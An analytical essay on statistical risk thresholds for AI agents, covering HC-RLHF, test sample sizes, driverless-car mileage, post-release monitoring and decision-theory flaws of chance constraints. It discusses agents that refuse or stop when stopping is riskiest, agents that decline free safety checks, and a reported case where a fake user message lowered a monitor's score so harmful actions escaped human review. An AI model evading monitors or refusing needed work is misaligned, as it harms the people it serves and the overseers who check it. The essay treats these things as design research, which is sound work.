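Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF's limit on a language model's average cost. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. K is larger when δ is smaller or there are fewer data. The researchers also multiply the usual statistical margins by two and four, because training checks the constraint many times on the same data. The finished model then answers prompts that it has not trained on, and a t-test decides whether to accept it.

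In 30 trials with a small model, τ = 0 and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test and then met the limit on a large separate data set. Thirty independent successes are just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But the trials weren't fully independent, because their training data came from resampling the same collection.

The limit may also have been easy to meet. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a larger model once with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The extra caution didn't seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF answer more helpful 55% of the time and the Safe RLHF answer 30% of the time.

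Limits on a cost model's output are hard to translate into a probability of harm. The cost model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, and adding the same constant to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, so a cost of 0 or −12 has no fixed meaning. To show that a language model meets a threshold Δ, a developer could have people label its answers to unseen prompts as harmful or harmless, then check that an upper bound on the harmful share is no higher than Δ.

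### How many runs a small threshold needs

If a policy's risk is exactly Δ, the probability that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − Δ)ⁿ. For a test that permits no failures, this has to be at most δ, so the test needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − Δ)

At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3/Δ. Each observed failure increases the number of runs required.

| Limit (Δ) | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
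|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Raising the confidence level requires fewer additional runs than tightening the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a 1% limit is met takes 299 runs without a failure. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% increases this to 688 runs, whereas lowering the limit to 0.1% at 95% confidence increases it to 2,995.

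The tester has to choose the permitted number of failures before testing. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs. The extension gives a policy with a 1% risk a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a risk of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even with a risk of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A planner or learner whose risk is just under a 1% limit will fail the test about 95% of the time, so its designer should train it to a stricter limit than the one being tested. A longer test that permits some failures also helps. If the tester permits up to ten failures in about 1,700 runs, the policy with a 0.5% risk passes about three-quarters of the time.

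A "run" here has to be the unit that the threshold covers. If an operator accepts a 1% chance of a bad outcome in a fleet's whole year of work, the test needs 299 failure-free fleet-years, or the same amount of simulated work. The operator can count jobs instead, but the total work is about the same because the limit per job is correspondingly smaller.

### The miles a driverless car would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation of this kind, which concerns driverless cars. The American death rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, their developers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

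Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take far more driving, 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are more frequent than deaths, so showing that they are no more common than with human drivers would take much less driving, 3.9 million miles if none occurred.

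Waymo's driverless taxis have covered 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Their figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The calculation also treats all the miles as evidence about one system, which is doubtful if the software changed.

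Evidence about ordinary crashes builds up sooner than evidence about fatal ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the study's 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But we can infer a low death rate from a low crash rate only if we know what proportion of crashes are fatal.

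### Testing for rarer failures

Engineers have several ways to study failures that ordinary testing would almost never produce. Each replaces some of the missing runs with an assumption.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in a simulator, then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely its conditions are in reality compared with the simulator:

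estimated risk = (1/n) × Σ over failed runs of P(conditions in reality) / P(conditions in the simulator)

Suppose a robot's sensor develops a fault in one run out of 10,000, and the robot crashes in 10% of those runs. Its risk is 1 in 100,000, so ordinary tests would rarely show a crash. If the simulator instead produces the fault in half of 1,000 runs, the robot will crash about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the fault's real probability divided by its simulated one, so the estimated risk is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

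The estimate depends on knowing how often the fault really happens. If the true figure is one run in 1,000, the risk is ten times as high. The method can also miss dangers that the tester didn't think to make more common. Suppose the robot also crashes in one out of every 10,000 runs without a sensor fault. The 500 fault-free runs have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the tester will underestimate the total risk by a factor of about 11.

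Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, to find failures in a simulator. The algorithm controls disturbances such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. This can reveal weaknesses that random testing would take years to find. But adding up the probabilities of the failures it finds gives only a lower bound on the risk, and showing that a threshold is met requires an upper bound. A search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk only if it would have found any important failure and the simulator is realistic enough for such failures to occur in it.

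A fault tree divides a failure into smaller events and combines their probabilities. For example, the office agent destroys a file for good only if it issues a harmful command, the filter misses the command and the backup fails. If these probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, and the events are independent, the total risk is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

Testing whole jobs would take about 30 million failure-free runs to support that limit. Testing the parts would take about 4,900, even with the stricter confidence levels needed to keep the chance of any misleading result within 5%.

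The calculation underestimates the risk when one cause can disable several protections. If a login error disables both the filter and the backup in one job out of 1,000, the risk is about 11 times higher than calculated. Testing each part separately can't reveal this, so the engineers have to look for shared causes and test the protections together. The filter's figure must also come from tests on commands like those the agent would issue. Because the agent rarely issues harmful commands, testers will probably have to write most of the examples, and the filter may catch those more often than real ones.

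### What changes after release

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to gauge the safety of autonomous vehicles accurately until many of them are on the road. Evidence gathered before release can also go out of date. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee, for example, assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests and to no others. If 1% of requests are dangerous during testing, the overall risk is 0.1%. If that share later rises to 5%, the overall risk rises to 0.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

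Users can also learn to get around a limit. If each version of a dangerous request has an independent 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who sends the model 30 versions has about a 96% chance of getting at least one. A test that tries only one attempt per user would miss this.

Developers can weaken the guarantee by testing repeatedly. After "no solution found", they will naturally adjust the agent and try again. Ten attempts with δ = 5% can have up to a 50% chance of approving an unsafe policy. Dividing δ among the attempts solves this with modestly more testing. With 0.5% for each attempt and a 1% limit, each test needs 528 failure-free runs instead of 299. If developers reuse the test data, they must learn nothing from a failed test except that it failed, because studying the failures would let them tailor the next version to those cases. Prinster and colleagues point out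 that choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe causes a similar bias.

Monitoring can detect some of these changes, but the operator needs a rule for when to suspend the agent. If the operator recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every job, the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. A betting score like the one Khosravi and Huo use avoids this. For a limit of 0.1% per job, the operator can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 10 after each failure and by about 0.991 after each success, and suspend the agent if the score reaches 20. As long as the risk stays within the limit, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the agent runs. If the risk is 1% from the start, the rule typically stops the agent within a few hundred jobs, after two or three failures.

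A long safe period makes this rule slow to react. After 1,000 successes, the score is about 0.0001, so it would reach 20 only after six failures close together. The operator can instead start a new score every month and raise the stopping level to 240, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over 12 months to at most 5%.

The rule also depends on how soon the operator learns of a failure. If a deleted file counts as lost only when someone asks for it within 90 days, a fleet that does 5,000 jobs per working day could complete about 300,000 jobs before the operator knows whether the file was lost. The operator can also monitor earlier signs, such as harmful commands that the filter blocked and unusual changes in users' requests. Only these earlier signs are useful for an event that must not happen even once.

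Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Past success supports only a limited expansion at each stage. After 3,000 failure-free jobs, an operator can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 0.1% per job. At that risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 10% over the next 100 jobs and 95% over the next 3,000.

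## When obeying the threshold leads to a worse decision

An agent can stay within its risk limit and still decide badly. Acts that are each permitted can add up to a forbidden one. Even with accurate estimates, the agent can also turn down free information, stop when stopping is the most dangerous option, or take nearly all of the permitted risk for a trivial gain. These last three faults come from the threshold rule itself, so a better risk estimator won't remove them.

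### A free test that the agent would rather skip

Suppose a project pays 10 whether or not it causes an accident. The risk of an accident is 4%, and the agent's limit is 5%. The agent can run a free test before starting. The test returns "hazard" in 10% of cases, where the risk is 40%, and "clear" in the rest, where the risk is zero.

| Rule | Expected payment | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 4% |
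| Test, and the limit applies again to the updated risk | 9 | 0% |
| Test, and the limit covers the whole plan | 10 | 4% |

If the limit applies again after the result, the agent has to stop in the hazard case, and its expected payment is only 9. An agent that maximises expected payment will therefore skip the test, although taking it would remove all of the risk and reduce the expected payment by a tenth. A designer can check for this fault by offering an agent free observations in a simulator and recording which ones it declines.

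If the limit covers the whole plan, the test has no downside for the agent, because it can go ahead whatever the result. But in one case out of ten, it goes ahead knowing that the risk is 40%.

An agent that maximises expected utility, with a cost assigned to accidents, has neither problem. If an accident costs 100, the project is worth 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6 without the test and 9 with it, so the agent would pay up to 3 for the test. The test's value is never negative, but it is zero if an accident costs less than 25, because going ahead is then worthwhile even after a "hazard" result.

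### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint leads to

0 > EVSI > EVPI

EVSI is the expected value of sample information, such as an imperfect test, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. In ordinary decision analysis, EVSI is never negative and EVPI is at least as large. In Blau's example, both are negative, and EVPI is lower.

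Two other tests of the project produce the same ordering. An imperfect test flags 1% of cases, in which the risk is 40%, and leaves a risk of about 3.6% in the rest. The agent stops only in the flagged cases and expects 9.9, so the test has a value of −0.1. A perfect test identifies the 4% of cases that would end in an accident, so the agent expects 9.6 and the test has a value of −0.4. The limit allows an uncertain agent to disregard a small chance of an accident. The agent loses that allowance after a perfect test, because every case is then either a certain accident or a certain success.

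Information can make an agent that obeys the threshold worse off only if the limit applies again after the agent has learned it. Under a whole-plan limit, the agent can ignore what it learns, so it does no worse than it would have without the information.

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints in the 1950s, disputed that there was a dilemma. They also complained that Blau had only hinted at how a series of wider philosophical objections applied to their method. Their original idea of a chance constraint fits the whole-plan reading. In the heating-oil problem, they wanted a rule for turning observations into decisions, and they let the optimisation choose which cases the rule would fail to cover. A plan to go ahead even after a "hazard" result is such a rule.

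The argument went on for more than a decade. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981) compared chance constraints with models that include the cost of correcting a bad result, and called the chance-constrained approach "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper's *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) said the critics' example was wrong. The critics' *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) called this a side issue.

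Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) offered another defence by introducing a utility function, which gives information a sensible value. But LaValle's *Response* to that paper (1987) pointed out that a decision problem with a utility function is not equivalent to one with a chance constraint, so a sensible value for information in the first problem doesn't refute Blau. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to "explain" the value of information in terms of a chance constraint.

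Applying the limit to the whole plan doesn't fully remove that difficulty. With a 5% limit on the whole plan, the free test of the project is worth nothing to the agent. With a 3% limit, an agent that doesn't randomise can't take the project untested, so the same test is worth 9, even though the project and the harm haven't changed. Blau's objection therefore holds against a limit that is reapplied after each observation, and Charnes and Cooper's version avoids it by covering the whole plan. Nau's note is better read as a warning against using either version to value information.

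### Going ahead despite bad news

The same choice between readings has come up in robotics. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but may contain rocks that damage the wheels. The limit is on average damage, which must be at most 5, rather than on a probability, but the difficulty is the same.

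In a simplified version, a rover heading for tunnel A gets an observation on the way that raises the expected damage to 8 half the time and lowers it to 2 the other half. The best plan is to continue in both cases, because the average is exactly 5 and the reward is 12. In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel where the expected damage exceeds the limit, although it could still switch to the other tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

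Replanning after the observation stops the violations, but the reward in the tests fell to 6.12. The rover entered tunnel A with a plan to continue whatever it saw, but after replanning it turned back half the time. It would have earned 10 by choosing the other tunnel at the start.

The proposed fix requires that, at every point the rover might reach, the damage so far plus the expected damage still to come is within the limit. The planner applies this requirement from the beginning, so it doesn't start plans that it will later abandon. It earned 10.00 with no violations. In a larger tunnel problem it earned 1.03, compared with 1.61 for a planner that broke the limit in half of its runs.

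The repaired rover is consistent, but it scores 10 by taking the route where it can't receive bad news. In the project example, the same rule would lead the agent to skip the test. A designer who adopts this rule should therefore make easy safety checks compulsory instead of letting the agent decide whether to run them.

A whole-plan limit can also barely constrain an agent in unlikely situations. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes someone who limits the expected share of their time spent broke to 30%. If their chance of winning the lottery is below 1 in 11, the best plan is to squander the money after a win, because winning is so unlikely that going broke afterwards doesn't push the average over the limit. An agent with a whole-plan limit could be just as reckless in an emergency that its designer considered very unlikely.

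Haviv, who raised the problem in 1996, proposed applying the limit to every possible course of events. That prevents squandering, but in Haviv's own example it leaves no acceptable policy. Whatever the agent does, the process has a 50% chance of entering a branch where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, which exceeds the limit of 12.5%. Chong and colleagues recommend limiting only what the decision controls, which here means leaving the unavoidable branch out of the constraint. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) handles Haviv's example with a "risk-to-go", an allowance for the remaining risk that keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan.

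### When every option exceeds the limit

Even a limit on controllable risk may leave an agent with no permitted option. Suppose a hospital's software agent prepares drug orders and may accept at most a 1% risk of serious harm to a patient. One patient needs treatment soon, and the usual doctor is two hours away.

| Option | Risk of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Give the full dose now | 3% |
| Give half the dose now | 2% |
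| Stop and wait two hours | 6% |

If the designer counted only harm from the agent's own orders, stopping would appear to have no risk, and the agent would choose it even though it is the most dangerous option. This fault can be hard to see in the agent's records, because they show a refusal and no accident. The operator has to find out what happened to the people whose requests the agent refused.

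Once the definition of harm includes delay, all three options exceed the limit. The lowest-risk rule of Brázdil and colleagues then selects the half dose. That rule does not take benefits into account, so it would select a treatment with a 2.00% risk over one with a 2.01% risk even if the second worked far better. The designer can fix this by temporarily raising the limit to slightly above the lowest achievable risk and letting the agent choose the best option within the new limit.

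Asking a person may be better still, depending on how quickly somebody answers. Suppose the agent can page another doctor, who answers in time in 90% of cases and reduces the risk to 0.5%. In the other 10%, the patient waits two hours and the risk is 6%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.05%. If the doctor answers in time in less than about 73% of cases, paging is worse than giving the half dose at once.

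The operator can improve on this by having the agent give the half dose as a fallback when nobody answers. If the short delay does no harm, the total risk is 0.65%, which is within the limit. But if the limit applies again after the unanswered page, it would forbid the half dose and leave the patient waiting. A doctor could prevent that by approving the fallback in advance.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for when an agent may act, retry, ask a person, wait or stop. If a mandatory check fails or its result is unknown, the agent must not act. If an action needs human review and no qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline, the agent must wait or stop.

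This prevents an agent from treating silence as permission, but Zabolotnii grants that stopping can be harmful too. Patients may get care late, people may be refused a service, equipment may stand idle, and some users may find it harder than others to reach one of the few reviewers. The contract therefore requires somebody to be responsible for a safe fallback. Zabolotnii didn't measure how much harm refusals would do in practice. In a simulated trial with 72 attempted actions, none led to a wait for an unavailable reviewer, so the trial provides no evidence about the situation in the hospital example.

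Before the agent starts, the operator should check where possible whether any plan meets the limit, as Ono and colleagues' algorithm does, because refusing a job is usually safer than abandoning it halfway.

### Just below the limit

Agents with a risk threshold often end up taking risks close to it. For example, an agent might have a 1% limit and three plans to choose from. The last column subtracts a penalty of 1,000 per failure, which is 10 for each percentage point of risk.

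| Plan | Reward | Estimated risk | Reward minus price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0.99% | 90.1 |
| Moderate | 97 | 0.30% | 94.0 |
| Slow | 60 | 0.05% | 59.5 |

With only the limit, the agent chooses the fast plan, which gains 3 over the moderate plan but has more than three times the risk. Across many decisions, this fault produces a cluster of estimated risks just below the limit. Estimation errors are more dangerous there, because even a small underestimate can hide a risk above the limit, whereas a risk estimated at 0.3% could be three times as high and still be within it.

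The decision can also depend on tiny changes in the estimate. If the moderate plan isn't available and the estimate for the fast plan rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, the agent switches to the slow plan and loses 40. A rise from 0.1% to 0.99% would not have changed its choice. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points and the true risk is 0.99%, the estimate will exceed the limit almost half the time. Two customers with nearly the same request could then receive opposite answers.

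A sharp cutoff also gives an attacker a clear target. Zabolotnii cites a research system that paused an agent's action for human review if a monitor scored it at 3 or more out of 10. In the developers' own tests, a fake user message lowered a harmful action's average score from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so the action would have avoided human review.

### A limit with a price beneath it

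The common repair is to keep the limit and also charge the agent for risk below it:

maximise E[total reward] − c × Pr(negative outcome) subject to Pr(negative outcome) ≤ Δ

Here c is a penalty that the designer chooses. It differs from λ, the penalty that a planner computes to meet the limit, because c applies even when the agent's risk is well below Δ. With c = 1,000, the agent in the table chooses the moderate plan whether the fast plan's estimated risk is 0.99% or 1.01%.

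The British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule has the same structure, and its price depends on how far a measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. Suppose a failure costs 1,000 and the operator considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it reaches three times the benefit. The price c is then 3,000. A safety measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents an expected loss of 1, and the agent will use it if it costs less than 3.

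In the project example, with a penalty above 25 per accident, an agent whose limit applies again after the free test no longer avoids the test, because it prefers a certain 9 to 10 minus the expected penalty for a 4% risk. With the same penalty, an agent with a whole-plan limit no longer goes ahead after a "hazard" result, because 10 minus the expected penalty for a 40% risk is negative.

This again requires stating harm in units of reward, which a threshold was supposed to avoid. But setting the penalty for harm wrongly does less damage here than it would without a threshold. If the penalty is far too low, the agent behaves like an ordinary threshold agent and still keeps to the limit. If it is too high, the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

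A penalty for risk can't help when every option exceeds the limit, and it doesn't always stop the agent from switching plans abruptly. If only the fast and slow plans are available, the agent still prefers the fast plan until that plan's estimated risk passes 1%, then switches to the slow one. The operator can collect more evidence or ask a person to decide when the estimate is too close to the limit to tell reliably whether the risk exceeds it.

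### When nobody trusts the agent's utilities

Expected-utility theory provides a general argument against threshold rules. Its independence condition requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same. The project example violates this condition. The agent would rather stop if it faced a 40% risk at the outset, but when that situation has only a 10% chance of arising, its best whole-plan policy is to go ahead. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any violation of independence leads to the decision maker avoiding information in some choice. The whole-plan agent escapes this only by carrying out decisions it would reject if it were starting afresh.

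That is a good reason to prefer expected utility when the utilities are right. But suppose an accident causes a loss of 1,000 and the agent has learned a loss of 10. If a job brings a gain of 50 and a 30% risk of an accident, the agent calculates its expected value as 47, when it is actually −250. The agent will take the job, and free information about the probabilities won't correct the mistake because the error is in the utilities. With a 5% limit, it would refuse. The limit keeps the expected loss from accidents to at most 50 per plan, however badly the agent misjudges the harm they do, as long as the risk estimate is correct and the definition of an accident covers that harm.

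Zabolotnii's experiments with a coding agent show a similar effect on a small scale. One rule added up three yes-or-no warnings, using weights from a software vendor's published example, and blocked a code change if the total reached 0.6. The largest weight was 0.45, so no single warning could block a change. A second rule blocked a change after any one warning. Of 63 constructed changes that the system should have blocked, the weighted rule let through 56. The second rule let through none, but it also blocked two of 87 harmless changes.

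With better weights and a lower cutoff, the weighted rule agreed with the single-warning rule on every case, so its earlier failure came from its settings. But both rules let through 35 of 79 faulty changes that another company's model had written, because neither could act on a problem that set off no warning. A threshold likewise protects against badly chosen utilities but not against a risk estimator that misses the danger.

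Expected utility is therefore the better choice for an agent whose losses people can price and whose utilities they have tested, such as one that manages a warehouse's stock. For an agent that learned its utilities from human feedback and could do serious harm if they were wrong, the threshold is the better choice despite its known faults. The designer can look for many of those faults before release by testing whether the agent ever declines free observations or has no permitted action. The designer should also set the penalty for risk below the limit, because an agent that underestimates the harm of an accident would set the penalty too low.
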